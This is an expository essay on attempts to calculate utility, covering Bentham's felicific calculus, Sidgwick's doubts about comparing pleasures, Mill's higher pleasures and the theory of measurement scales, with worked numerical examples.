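# Computational utilitarianism from Bentham's felicific calculus to machine ethics prototypes

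## What would it take to calculate utility?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should do whatever produces the most good, counting everyone's good equally. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham first set it out clearly in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. Because the theory is about amounts of good, philosophers have tried to calculate them ever since, joined later by economists and psychologists, and in this century by computer scientists. Computational utilitarianism is a convenient name for these attempts.

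The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* points out that utilitarianism's popular slogan, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", is misleading. Suppose a policy makes nine people happier by 1 point each and one person less happy by 20 points. Most people gain, but total happiness falls by 11, so a utilitarian would oppose the policy.

In *Modern utilitarianism*, the philosopher Broome divides the older form of the doctrine into four principles. Consequentialism says that one should do whichever available act has the best consequences. The principle of personal good says that the goodness of a state of affairs is its goodness for people, though nearly all utilitarians now include animals. Additivity says that goodness for people is the sum of their individual wellbeing, so that G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ and so on. Hedonism says that a person's wellbeing is the balance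 of pleasure over pain in their life. Together these principles amount to hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if no available alternative yields more pleasure minus pain, counting everyone affected equally.

Few modern authors accept all four without reservation, and a utilitarian can give up one and keep the rest. Hedonism has lost the most support. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could simulate any pleasant experience a person wanted. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Preference utilitarians therefore count satisfied preferences instead of pleasure.

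### The meanings of "utility"

Utility ordinarily means usefulness, and Bentham meant something close to that. *Utility* (Broome, 1991) quotes his definition, a "property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit", pleasure or happiness. A fire has utility in this sense because it warms people. Economists later used the word for the benefit itself, and a person's utility came to mean that person's own wellbeing.

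Economists then gave "utility" a technical meaning as well, which Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, says has done a good deal of damage. In this sense, utilities are numbers that represent preferences, and the preferred option always gets the higher number. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, then 3, 2 and 1 are utilities for the three drinks, and so are 90, 2 and 1. These numbers don't measure how good the drinks are for the person, who might prefer a glass of acid because they think it is beer. A stricter version, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, uses a person's choices between gambles to narrow down the numbers. Many economists came to treat those numbers as amounts of wellbeing. Broome objects that nothing in the definition supports this, since a cautious person's choices may reflect their caution as well as the value of the prizes.

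In the classical calculation, utility means pleasure minus pain. One can apply the same arithmetic to satisfied preferences or to numbers inferred from choices, but the total no longer measures pleasure minus pain.

### The calculation

Written out in full, the calculation is short. For each available act *a*, work out

V(a) = Σᵢ Σₒ p(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

where *i* runs over all the people affected and *o* over all the outcomes the act might have. The term p(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if someone does *a*, and uᵢ(o) is the utility of that outcome for person *i*. The right act is the one with the largest V.

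Using probabilities departs from the strictest classical view, on which an act's actual consequences determine whether it was right, but anyone who has to decide beforehand can only use expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. On the strict view Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, whereas she acted rightly if her act is judged by the consequences she could reasonably expect.

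To illustrate the formula, suppose three neighbours have a field for one evening and can put on either an outdoor concert or a film in a tent. The chance of a dry evening is 0.7, and the weather affects only the concert.

| | Concert, dry (0.7) | Concert, rain (0.3) | Film (certain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | −1 | 3 |
| Bob | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Cat | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | −2 | 8 |

The concert comes to 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−2) = 7.8. The film comes to 8, so the neighbours ought to show the film.

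Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. If Ann would get 2.5 points of pleasure from the film instead of 3, the film's total drops to 7.5 and the concert wins. If the chance of a dry evening is 0.75, the concert's total rises to 8.5 and it also wins. If one of Ann's points stands for twice as much pleasure as one of Bob's or Cat's, her row has to be doubled, and the concert wins by 14.5 to 11. Each change illustrates a different kind of difficulty, and together these difficulties cover most of what has gone wrong with attempts to calculate utility.

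*Measurement* is the difficulty of assigning meaningful numbers to how good or bad one person's experience or life is. Ann may know she would enjoy the concert more than the film, but it is much less clear what would make scores of 10 and 3 correct and scores of 10 and 2.5 incorrect.

*Prediction* is the difficulty of working out the possible consequences of each available act and how likely they are. The neighbours' table covers one evening, with nine utilities and one uncertain event. A choice between two laws that affect a million people, with ten possible outcomes each, would take twenty million utilities, and the effects of a law last longer. Critics have long objected that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act for everyone for all time. Utilitarians mostly reply that nobody has to, because the principle of utility is a standard of rightness, not a procedure for making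 decisions. Bentham did not expect people to run through the calculation before every moral judgment, just as golfers do not compute forces before a shot, though the laws of physics govern where the ball goes. This reply defends the theory against the objection, but it is not much help to someone who wants to calculate utility. Even a utilitarian who recommends rules of thumb needs some reason to think that these rules produce more utility than others would.

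*Commensuration* is the difficulty of putting different kinds of good, or different people's welfare, on one scale. Hedonists face less of this difficulty than others, but they still need a rate at which pleasure offsets pain, because pleasure is not just the absence of pain. G. E. Moore also counted beauty and knowledge as goods, so anyone who follows him has to set more such rates. Some philosophers think that no rate exists for certain pairs of values.

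Commensuration across people is called *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment that one person gains or loses more welfare than another. One can learn which of two things Jones prefers by asking which Jones would choose if only one were available. But no such test shows whether Jones wants something done more strongly than Smith wants it left undone, because the two would choose differently. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with Amartya Sen's view that a planner may need such comparisons to rank social alternatives.

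*The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel, 2023) distinguishes comparing people's gains and losses from comparing how well off they are. The formula requires only the first, so the neighbours don't need to know whether Ann has a better life than Cat. Compared with the film, the concert is worth an expected 3.7 points more to Ann, 0.5 less to Bob and 3.4 less to Cat, a net loss of 0.2.

### Which numbers can be added

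Whether a sum of numbers is meaningful depends on the scale they come from. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how far one can alter the numbers without losing the information they represent.

An *ordinal* scale shows only order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, gypsum is 2, topaz 8 and diamond 10. Two and eight make ten, but as Nebel remarks, the hardness of diamond is in no sense the sum of the hardnesses of gypsum and topaz. Any other numbers that rose in the same order would describe the minerals equally well.

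Sums of ranks fail for the same reason. Suppose Ann and Bob each rank three outcomes from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). One act gives Ann her best outcome and Bob his worst, for a total of 3 + 1 = 4. A compromise gives both of them the middle outcome, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4, so the two acts tie. The numbers 1, 2 and 10 express the same rankings, but with them the compromise loses by 4 to 11. With 1, 9 and 10, it wins by 18 to 11.

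On an *interval* scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the standard examples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, and the first is no longer double the second. Ratios of differences stay the same after conversion. The step from 30 to 60 °C is three times the step from 30 to 40 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 54 and 18 degrees.

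A *ratio* scale has a real zero, as length does. A plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in inches, because the conversion multiplies every length by the same number. Interval and ratio scales are both called *cardinal* because differences between their numbers are meaningful.

An interval scale is enough to compare the concert and the film, as long as all three neighbours share a unit. Adding 100 to everything in Ann's row raises the total for both acts by 100, so the film still leads by 0.2. The zero matters when an act affects how many people there will be. Two people at 5 points each make 10, and three people at 4 points each make 12, so the larger population seems to contain more utility. If the zero moves up by 3 points, the totals become 4 and 3. Unless something other than convention fixes the zero, there is no answer to which population has more utility.

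### Is utility a quantity at all?

All this assumes that there is an amount of utility to be found. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, the psychologist Michell (1997) separates the task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the task of measuring it, which are easily confused. An attribute is a quantity only if any two amounts of it are either equal or differ by a further amount of the same attribute, and if amounts can be added in any order or grouping with the same result. (Michell adds two conditions that rule out gaps.) Pleasure may not meet these conditions, and whether it does is a question of fact.

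Whether pleasure is a quantity and how to measure it are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. Temperatures and densities cannot be added together the way weights can, yet physicists have good indirect evidence that both are quantities. Pleasure could likewise have an amount even though no instrument measures it, and a questionnaire that yields a number from 0 to 10 is not evidence that it does.

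A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years over whether anyone could measure sensation. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations meant. Stevens proposed a looser standard, which was to call any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule measurement and then ask which kind of scale resulted. Psychologists readily adopted this definition. Michell found 44 books in a university library that defined measurement, and 39 of them used a formula of Stevens's type. Michell objects that the definition lets researchers skip the question of whether there is a quantity to measure. The objection has some force for utilitarians, because their conclusions depend on the sum of the scores and not just on the scores themselves.

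Lengths can be added because rods can be laid end to end, and the length of the combined rod is the sum of the separate lengths. Nebel looks for an operation that could play the same role for wellbeing. One candidate is joining stretches of life one after another. This requires that the order of the stretches make no difference, but many people think a life that improves is better than the same stretches in reverse. It also implies that enough barely worthwhile time would outweigh a wonderful life of any length. Another candidate is putting lives side by side in a population and asking how good the population is. Its goodness behaves like a sum only if the total is all that matters, which egalitarians deny. Nebel also considers one person living many lives in succession, but doubts that repeating a good life would always be an improvement.

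Nebel concludes that philosophers cannot take the sum of wellbeing for granted, not that it is a fiction. Much depends on what wellbeing is. A hedonist can insist that the order of the stretches matters only through its effect on the pleasure people feel in them, and may be content to accept the rest.

### Who tried

The attempts differ mainly in what they use for *u*. Bentham proposed to score pleasures and pains by their intensity, duration and several other dimensions. Sidgwick kept pleasure but trusted only rough comparisons, while the economist Francis Edgeworth hoped in 1881 for a proper unit. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, Lenfant's review of Ivan Moscati's history of the subject, follows the economists' work. Economists of the 1870s still thought of utility as something with units. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto moved towards treating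 it as a mere index of preference, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought back cardinal numbers by deriving them from preferences between gambles. Other economists, including A. C. Pigou, had meanwhile turned to money as a stand-in for welfare. Decision analysts later built scoring methods for conflicting goals, and psychologists went back to asking people how they felt. In the 2000s researchers wrote the first utilitarian programs, including JEREMY, named after Bentham. More recent systems learn their values from human judgments.

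## What did Bentham's felicific calculus tell people to do?

The philosopher Francis Hutcheson, a forerunner of Bentham, published an inquiry into beauty and virtue in 1725. In the subtitle of the first edition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, he promised an attempt to introduce "a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". The blog Footnotes from Innerpeffray (2013) discusses one of his simpler formulas, B = M/A. B is benevolence, or how virtuous the person is. M is the "moment of good", or how much good they do, and A is their ability to do good. If a rich woman with an ability of 200 and a poor woman with an ability of 20 each do 20 units of good, the rich woman scores 0.1 and the poor woman scores 1.

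Hutcheson's formula measures a person's virtue. If the rich woman did twice as much good, she would still score only 0.2, although a utilitarian would prefer her gift to the poor woman's. According to *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, Hutcheson also taught that the moral act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. Bentham adopted that principle without knowing Hutcheson's version of it. He left the agent's virtue out of the calculation and counted only consequences.

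Bentham described his method in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Most people now call it the felicific calculus, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) notes that he did not. Utility here means pleasure minus pain.

### Seven circumstances and six steps

Four circumstances determine how much a pleasure or pain matters to the person who feels it: intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it will come). Two more matter in judging the act that causes it. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. Bentham adds that these two are strictly properties of the act, not of the pleasure. An evening's drinking can be equally pleasant whether or not a hangover follows, but the hangover still counts against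 the drinking. The last circumstance is extent, the number of people who feel the effects.

To judge an act, Bentham begins with one of the people it affects most directly and takes six steps:

1. Value each pleasure that the act seems to produce for that person at first.
2. Value each pain that it seems to produce at first.
3. Value each pleasure that seems likely to come later.
4. Value each pain that seems likely to come later.
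5. Add up the pleasures, add up the pains, and take the balance. This is the good or bad tendency of the act for that person.
6. Do the same for everyone else whose interests are at stake. Add up the good balances, add up the bad ones, and take the difference.

Fecundity and purity don't need their own scores, because steps 3 and 4 already include the later feelings. Extent is the number of people for whom one repeats the process. That leaves four circumstances to score.

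Suppose Dora wants to practise the trumpet for two hours tonight, and Ed lives next door. All the effects come within a day, so Dora can ignore propinquity (how soon a feeling comes). She values each feeling by multiplying its intensity, duration in hours and probability.

| Step | Feeling | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dora enjoys playing | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | +9 |
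| 2 | Dora's lips get sore | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | Dora enjoys tomorrow's rehearsal more | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 4 | Dora is tired in the morning | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | Ed has to listen | 3 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| 4 | Ed is tired at work | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | −2 |

Dora's balance is +9 and Ed's is −8, so the act has a good tendency of 1. But the 3 for Ed's annoyance is a guess, and Ed himself might not be able to say whether it should be 3 or 4. If it should be 4, his balance is −10, the total is −1, and the act has a bad tendency.

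Bentham's chapter contains no rule about multiplying and no unit of intensity. He writes only that the value of a pleasure will be "greater or less" according to its circumstances. Multiplication is a natural choice, since a pleasure that lasts no time, or has no chance of happening, is worth nothing. But it assumes that a feeling with a score of 4 is twice as strong as one with a score of 2. If it is four times as strong, Dora should square the intensities, which also fits what Bentham wrote. Her practice then wins by 50 to 20, or by 50 to 34 if Ed's annoyance is a 4.

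The six steps also apply to only one act at a time. A positive balance means that practising tonight would do more good than harm, but that is not enough to make it the right act. Dora might do better to practise in the afternoon while Ed is out. To find out, she has to repeat the steps for that option and any others.

### The missing unit of intensity

Duration and propinquity can be measured in units of time, and certainty, in a sense, in units of probability. Bentham acknowledged in his *Codification Proposal* of 1822 that intensity is "not susceptible of precise expression", although the other circumstances are (quoted in Warke 2000, *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*). By then he had a way to combine those others. He multiplied the duration of a pleasure by its probability and discounted the result for delay at the going rate of interest. Ten hours of pleasure with a probability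 of 0.5, a year from now, would come to about 4.8 hours if the interest rate were 5%. Warke calls the resulting quantity the "dose". Mild contentment and ecstasy can come in equal doses, so one still has to weight each dose by its intensity.

The same gap appears in Bentham's defence of the method. He argues in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that people already reason this way whenever they see their own interests clearly, and he gives the price of land as an example. An estate is valuable for the pleasures it brings its owner and the pains it averts. Everyone understands that its value depends on how long the owner will have it, how certain they are to get it, and how soon. But the intensity of the pleasures "is never thought of", Bentham writes, because it depends on what each owner does with the land. Buyers ignore fecundity and purity for the same reason.

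The example therefore supports only the parts of the method that were already easy to measure. A legislator deciding which of two people should have the land has to consider intensity if the aim is to produce the most pleasure, whereas a seller can ignore it because the land goes to whoever pays the most.

In his manuscripts Bentham tried using money to measure pleasure and pain. *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780* (Sverdlik, 2025) describes an early one called "Value", from the late 1770s. In it Bentham considers what a person would pay to have a pleasant experience or avoid a painful one, and suggests that legislators could use such payments as an indirect measure of pleasure and pain. *Bentham on Mensuration* (Quinn, 2013) quotes his argument that money directly measures the pleasure of receiving it. For other pleasures and pains, Bentham argues, money may be an indirect measure,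 but it is "the only one such pain or pleasure will admit of". In another manuscript he observes that money, unlike pleasure and pain, divides into parts that people can count.

*The Rationale of Punishment*, which editors compiled from Bentham's manuscripts, applies the calculus by using the offender's average daily earnings as the exchange rate between fines and imprisonment. For a labourer who earns 2 shillings a day, thirty days in prison would be equivalent to a fine of 60 shillings. This is easy to calculate, but it measures the labourer's lost wages rather than the misery of prison.

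Bentham knew that money was a limited measure of happiness. He held that an extra pound brings less happiness to a rich person than to a poor one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A poor man who would pay only £5 for a theatre seat might therefore enjoy the play more than a rich man who would pay £10. Bentham also accepted that some pains, such as the pain of losing one's honour, might be impossible to price.

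### Adding up different people's happiness

Step 6 requires everyone's balances to be in the same unit. Bentham admitted in a manuscript that adding different people's happiness is, strictly speaking, a fiction. One man's happiness is never another man's, he wrote, so the amounts stay as separate after the addition as before, and one might as well add twenty apples to twenty pears. He still kept the addition as a postulate, because he thought all political reasoning would stop without it.

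Bentham gave a similar justification in a French manuscript on wealth and happiness, which Quinn quotes. In it, he sets aside each individual's particular sensibility and all their circumstances except their wealth. He explains that nobody can observe a person's sensibility, and that one cannot state any general proposition without ignoring such differences.

In his writing on punishment, Bentham insisted that the same penalty can be much harsher for one person than for another. Taking away pen and ink, for example, is a severe punishment for a professional author, but most prisoners would hardly notice the loss.

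Warke suggests a way of adding up people's pleasures and pains that follows Bentham's maxim "Everybody to tell for one, nobody for more than one". He gives each person a weight for how strongly they respond to each kind of pleasure or pain, then scales the weights so that each person's add up to the same total. In his example, two friends, Ben and Geri, are choosing between exhibitions by the photographers Robert Mapplethorpe and Ansel Adams. Ben finds some of Mapplethorpe's pictures impious, but Geri doesn't mind them. After scaling, Ben would get 6.8 units of pleasure from the Mapplethorpe and 9 from the Adams, while Geri would get 7.2 and 6. The totals are 14 for the Mapplethorpe and 15 for the Adams, so they should choose the Adams.

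The result depends heavily on the scaling. If Geri feels everything twice as strongly as these numbers imply, her scores would be 14.4 and 12, and the Mapplethorpe would win by 21.2 to 21. Utilitarians usually take counting everyone equally to mean that a given amount of pleasure counts the same whoever feels it. On that view, Geri's stronger feelings should count in full, but Warke's scaling removes the difference in strength before the scores are added.

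Scholars also disagree about whether Bentham thought one person's pleasures could be added together. Warke argues that Bentham did not, because he saw no common denominator between different kinds of pleasure, such as the pleasures of sight and of friendship. On this reading, happiness is a list of quantities, and a person weighing one kind against another may have no exact answer. Quinn points to a manuscript in which Bentham compares the pleasures that make up happiness to the pence that make up a pound. Pence are all alike, so the comparison is hard to reconcile with Warke's view.

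### A procedure or a checklist?

Read literally, the chapter gives people a procedure to carry out, with numbered steps and an instruction to "sum up" the values. Bentham had worked on the scheme in manuscript before the book came out, and he was still refining it in 1822. Quinn argues that Bentham was committed to measuring the outcomes of rules and regarded giving up calculation as giving up rationality. In one manuscript, Bentham called anyone who abandons calculation to follow a hostile passion "an enemy to mankind".

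In the *Introduction*, Bentham excuses both everyday moral judgments and "every legislative or judicial operation" from the full calculation. He says legislators and judges can still keep the process in view, and the more closely they follow it, the more exact their reasoning will be.

This suggests reading the chapter as a checklist, most likely for legislators. *Bentham and Criminal Law* explains that Bentham wrote the book to introduce a code of criminal law, and the chapter opens with the legislator's need to understand the value of pleasures and pains. Warke agrees that Bentham wanted to rank acts mainly to help legislators and judges, not to tell individuals what to do.

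If Bentham meant anyone to carry out the full procedure, we would expect him to do so in his drafts of that code. Sverdlik went through about 1,300 pages of them, covering around ninety offences. Very few entries give a complete account of the harm an offence causes, and Bentham almost never works out systematically whether punishing it would do more good than harm. He never finished a quantitative treatment of any question in criminal law.

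Part of the reason was a lack of data, since England kept no national crime statistics in 1780. When Bentham argued that hard labour would deter murderers better than hanging, he had to rely on his belief that violent criminals were used to risking death but hated work. He came closer to a real calculation in 1798, when he sketched the monetary costs and benefits of patrolling the roads outside towns to prevent highway robbery. But he didn't know how many robberies the patrols would prevent, how much taxpayers would pay to avoid them, or what the patrols would cost.

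The economist Wesley Mitchell similarly argued in a 1918 article, "Bentham's Felicific Calculus", that Bentham relied in practice on classification, not calculation. The historian Élie Halévy also wondered whether Bentham had given in too much to his taste for classifying. The checklist reading does seem to describe Bentham's practice better, but it fits his aims less well. He called for official records of prisoners as early as 1778 and drafted a bill to collect national crime figures twenty years later, which would be odd if he had meant the arithmetic only as a figure of speech.

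A checklist can sometimes settle a question without numbers. One of the draft entries asks whether the law should punish sex between men. Bentham reasoned that it gives pleasure to those who consent to it and neither alarms nor endangers anyone else. Some people feared that tolerating it would reduce the population, but he found that the evidence from ancient Greece did not support them. Having found pleasure and almost no pain, he concluded that the act was not harmful. Sverdlik still finds this argument convincing as far as it goes. The same entry also shows how much the method depends on one's factual assumptions. In it, Bentham calls masturbation "incontestably pernicious", probably because a leading physician of the time, S. A. D. Tissot, had said so.

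Bentham also made a rough comparison when the two sides seemed far apart. In an essay on lotteries, he admitted that it is hard to weigh a mainly intense pleasure against a mainly long one, but he could not believe that a moment's regret over a losing ticket outweighs the long pleasure of hoping to win.

Dora and Ed's case is harder because the pleasures and pains on both sides are substantial and their totals are close. Going through the checklist might remind Dora that Ed has to work in the morning. But to decide whether his annoyance outweighs her enjoyment, she would need to measure the intensity of both on the same scale, and Bentham could not tell her how.

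## Why did Sidgwick think pleasures could be compared only roughly?

Even if Ed moved away, Dora would sometimes have to compare the intensities of her own pleasures. To choose between an evening of trumpet practice and an evening at the cinema, she would need to know which pleasure was stronger and by how much. Sidgwick examined this simpler problem at length in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), which first came out in 1874 and which he kept revising until his death. Book II mostly leaves aside comparisons between people because it deals with egoistic hedonism, the view that each person should seek their own greatest happiness. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, but he says in a preface that he criticised the hedonistic method as freely as he criticised ordinary morality. Utility here still means pleasure minus pain.

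### What the method assumes

In Sidgwick's method, a person imagines the series of feelings that would follow from each course of action, judges which is preferable on the whole, and acts accordingly. Nobody could work through every contingency, but Sidgwick thinks a person can ignore obviously foolish options and remote possibilities, as a general does when planning a march.

The method makes sense only if pleasures and pains have definite amounts. Sidgwick thinks people exercising ordinary prudence assume that any two of them stand in a finite ratio. If so, duration can make up for intensity. When one pleasure is three times as intense as another, ten minutes of it equal half an hour of the weaker one. He adds that hedonism could work without finite ratios. If the smallest amount of one kind of pleasure outweighed any amount of another kind, people could ignore the lesser kind whenever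 the greater was at stake.

Sidgwick's scale also needs a neutral point, which he calls the hedonistic zero, because pains have to be subtracted from pleasures. Without it, Dora could not tell whether an extra hour of some dull feeling would add to her total or reduce it. The exact neutral state may never occur, though he thinks something very close to it is common. He rejects Epicurus's doctrine that freedom from pain is the highest pleasure, which would put the top of the scale where the zero belongs.

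Finally, people must be able to know how pleasant their feelings are, and this depends on what pleasure is. Herbert Spencer had defined it as a feeling that we try to bring into consciousness and keep there. Sidgwick objects that the strength of an impulse is a poor guide to pleasantness. Exciting pleasures move people more than their pleasantness warrants, and most people try hard to escape being tickled although it hardly hurts. He also finds no single quality, comparable to sweetness, that all enjoyments share. He therefore defines pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable in itself, apart from its causes and effects. Shaver's *Sidgwick on Pleasure* defends this definition against recent objections. Under this definition, only the person having a feeling can directly judge how pleasant it is, and only while the feeling lasts.

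### Comparing pleasures in imagination

Sidgwick accepts that people compare pleasures all the time, often without hesitation, but he thinks the way they do it allows only rough comparisons. Judging how intense a pleasure is requires comparing it with another feeling, and two pleasures felt at once tend to interfere with each other or blend together. At least one of the feelings is therefore usually remembered or guessed at, and both are when someone is choosing what to do next.

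Sidgwick based this view on comparing his own pleasures. Over a good dinner he could sometimes tell which dish or wine gave him more pleasure, but very often he could not. He noticed a difference between two kinds of exercise only if one had been markedly agreeable or tedious. Pleasures of different kinds were even harder to compare, and he usually reached no confident answer when he compared labour with rest, or understanding a piece of science with doing someone a kindness. Perhaps the hardest task was to say how much pleasure exactly balances a given pain. This evidence is one man's introspection, but anyone can make the same comparisons.

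The judgments also change from day to day. Sidgwick could easily recall the discomfort of waiting to be seasick, but not the nausea itself, although he remembered judging at the time that the nausea was far worse. Past hardships can seem pleasant because people recall the excitement more easily than the pain. Psychologists have since found large errors of this kind in experiments. Present mood also affects the judgments. People underrate food when they have just eaten and overrate it when they are hungry, and people in danger long for rest and forget that it can be boring.

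Philosophers had often recommended estimating pleasures in a calm state of mind. Sidgwick replies that some pleasures require strong desire or excitement, and a calm person is unlikely to appreciate them. Judging a pleasure while feeling it also has drawbacks. Someone absorbed in one activity tends to think little of other activities, and close attention can weaken a very intense pleasure. Sidgwick considers this last problem minor because people can wait for a lull and judge the pleasure then, though this again relies on memory, if only over a few minutes.

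### An assumption that experience cannot verify

Suppose Dora judges that a concert gave her twice as much pleasure as a walk. She could check a similar claim about the lengths of two planks by laying them side by side, but she can't feel the two pleasures together exactly as she felt them separately. She has only a belief about what she would find if she could. Sidgwick concludes that it is an a priori assumption that pleasures have definite degrees, and that experience cannot positively verify it. In its favour he says only that reflection irresistibly suggests it and that experience does not contradict it.

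This does not show that pleasures lack definite degrees, since Dora's vague answers might come from a poor memory. The argument also does not rule out indirect evidence for such degrees, like the evidence that temperature is a quantity.

Even if the degrees exist, people still have to find out what they are. Sidgwick recommends making several estimates in different moods and averaging them. Dora might estimate on five occasions how many times as pleasant the concert was as the walk, and get 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, for an average of 2. Averaging reduces errors that vary between occasions. But if she is always somewhat more receptive to music than to walking, all five estimates are too high and so is the average. Sidgwick suspects that everyone always has some bias of this sort. People can correct for the biases they notice, but they can never tell how accurate the result is.

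### Other people's experience

Even an accurate record of past pleasures would be an uncertain guide to future ones, because people tire of old pleasures and acquire new tastes. Sidgwick remarks that the most careful estimate of a girl's pleasures would not be much use to her as a young woman. People can also change their tastes on purpose. Someone who has never enjoyed art might come to love it after years of training, but the training sometimes fails. They have to decide whether to give up other pleasures for it before they know whether it will work.

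Sidgwick doubts that other people's experience can settle such comparisons. Plato argued that the philosopher's life is more pleasant than the sensualist's because the philosopher has experienced both kinds of pleasure and prefers the intellectual kind. Sidgwick finds this argument plainly inadequate, since the philosopher may have been born with a weak capacity for sensual enjoyment, and the sensualist might get very little from philosophy. An old man who warns a young one that some pleasure is not worth pursuing may have forgotten how good it was. To rely on such advice, one needs to know that the adviser observes their own feelings accurately and responds to pleasures in the same proportions as oneself.

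### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill had relied on experienced judges for a larger claim, that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) quotes the passage of *Utilitarianism* in which Mill calls it absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when people judge everything else by quality as well. To compare two pleasures, Mill would ask people who know both well. One pleasure is higher in quality if nearly all of them prefer it, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other they could enjoy. Where the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill adds that quantity must be settled the same way, because only people who have felt both pleasures can say which is more intense.

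Sidgwick's reply to Plato also applies to Mill's judges, who may not be representative of other people. Sidgwick also thought Mill's claim about quality was inconsistent with hedonism. If the aim is the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, people ought to prefer pleasures in proportion to their pleasantness, and a difference in quality can count only if it is really a difference in quantity. Bronaugh (2020), in *The Utility of Quality*, notes that Sidgwick did not believe Mill meant this. Sidgwick doubted that someone who chooses the less pleasant of two pleasures for its quality is still aiming at the greatest happiness.

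People sometimes call a less pleasant experience nobler, but Sidgwick thinks they then prefer something other than the feeling itself. Someone who would rather struggle through a difficult poem than play an enjoyable game, for example, may value understanding the poem. If they considered only how the two experiences feel, he thinks, they could prefer one only for its pleasantness. This follows almost directly from his definition of pleasure, so a reader who rejects the definition has less reason to accept the argument.

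Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, defends Mill by comparing pleasures to wine. Both vary separately in quality and quantity, and a person can trade some quality for some quantity, or the reverse. On this reading, Mill can remain a hedonist without claiming that a higher pleasure outweighs any amount of a lower one. But the calculation then needs a rate for trading quality against quantity. Suppose a poem yields 10 units of pleasure and a game yields 20. If the poem's quality makes each of its units count three times, the poem is worth more, 30 to 20. If each counts one and a half times, the game is worth more, 20 to 15. Mill's judges could prefer the poem without establishing which rate to use in the next case.

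### Can pleasures form a sum?

The Oxford idealist T. H. Green thought the whole project was confused, and called the phrase "the greatest possible sum of pleasures" intrinsically unmeaning. He first argued that pleasant feelings cannot be added, apparently because each is over before the next begins. Sidgwick replies that the same is true of hours and days, which people add without difficulty. Green later conceded that people can add pleasures in thought, and denied only that they can add them in enjoyment. That concession is enough for Sidgwick, since hedonists do not expect to enjoy a lifetime's happiness all at once.

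Green also held that nobody can conceive of pleasure apart from the conditions that produce it. Sidgwick grants that watching a tragedy involves very different thoughts from watching a farce, but says he could still decide confidently which he would enjoy more.

These replies show that successive pleasures can be added, but they do not supply the amounts to add. Every hour is the same length, but one hour may be much more pleasant than the next. In *Arithmetic and goodness*, Sturch (2001) reports that the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who was not a hedonist, also defended the idea of a sum by citing cases where it clearly applies. For instance, two equally pleasant hours of swimming contain twice as much pleasure as one. Sturch replies that such sums work only when like is compared with like. In other cases, people first judge which of two states is better. If Dora scores a swim at 6 and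 a letter from a friend at 4 because she prefers the swim, the numbers record her preference and give her no new reason for it.

Sidgwick describes a further difficulty with pleasures felt at the same time. The pleasure of a work of art depends on how its elements fit together, and can be far greater than the sum of the pleasures they would give separately. To find out how enjoyable a song is, someone would have to judge it as a whole rather than score the words and the tune separately and add the scores.

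### Common sense and the causes of pleasure

Sidgwick argues that consulting common opinion about what brings happiness does not solve the problem of unreliable introspection. Common opinion seems to pool the experience of many generations, so that individual errors cancel out, but he objects that it describes the average person at best. To correct it for their own case, individuals have to go back to introspection. It also draws on a narrower range of experience than it seems to, because most people in his time spent their lives warding off hunger and discomfort and had little leisure for trying other pleasures. And people tend to assume that whatever they strongly desire will make them happy. Many, for example, sacrifice a good deal for fame after death, which they will never experience.

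Common opinion also contradicts itself. Sidgwick observes that people exhaust themselves pursuing wealth and rank, yet readily agree that happiness is as easy to find in a cottage as in a palace, and that plain food tastes as good to a hungry labourer as luxuries do to the rich. Philosophers observe their feelings more carefully than most people do, but those feelings are less typical. Thomas Hobbes, for example, declared that the pleasures of curiosity were far more intense than any bodily pleasure. Sidgwick still finds some rough guidance, and agrees with Bentham that happiness rises more slowly than wealth.

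Sidgwick finds no scientific theory of what causes pleasure that might let people deduce, more reliably than they can by comparing pleasures, which acts would make them happiest. Sir William Hamilton held that pleasure accompanies the unimpeded use of our powers, but obstacles are part of the fun of games and sports. Spencer held that pleasure accompanies a medium level of activity in the organs of the body, but this does not explain why eating is usually pleasant while getting dressed is neutral.

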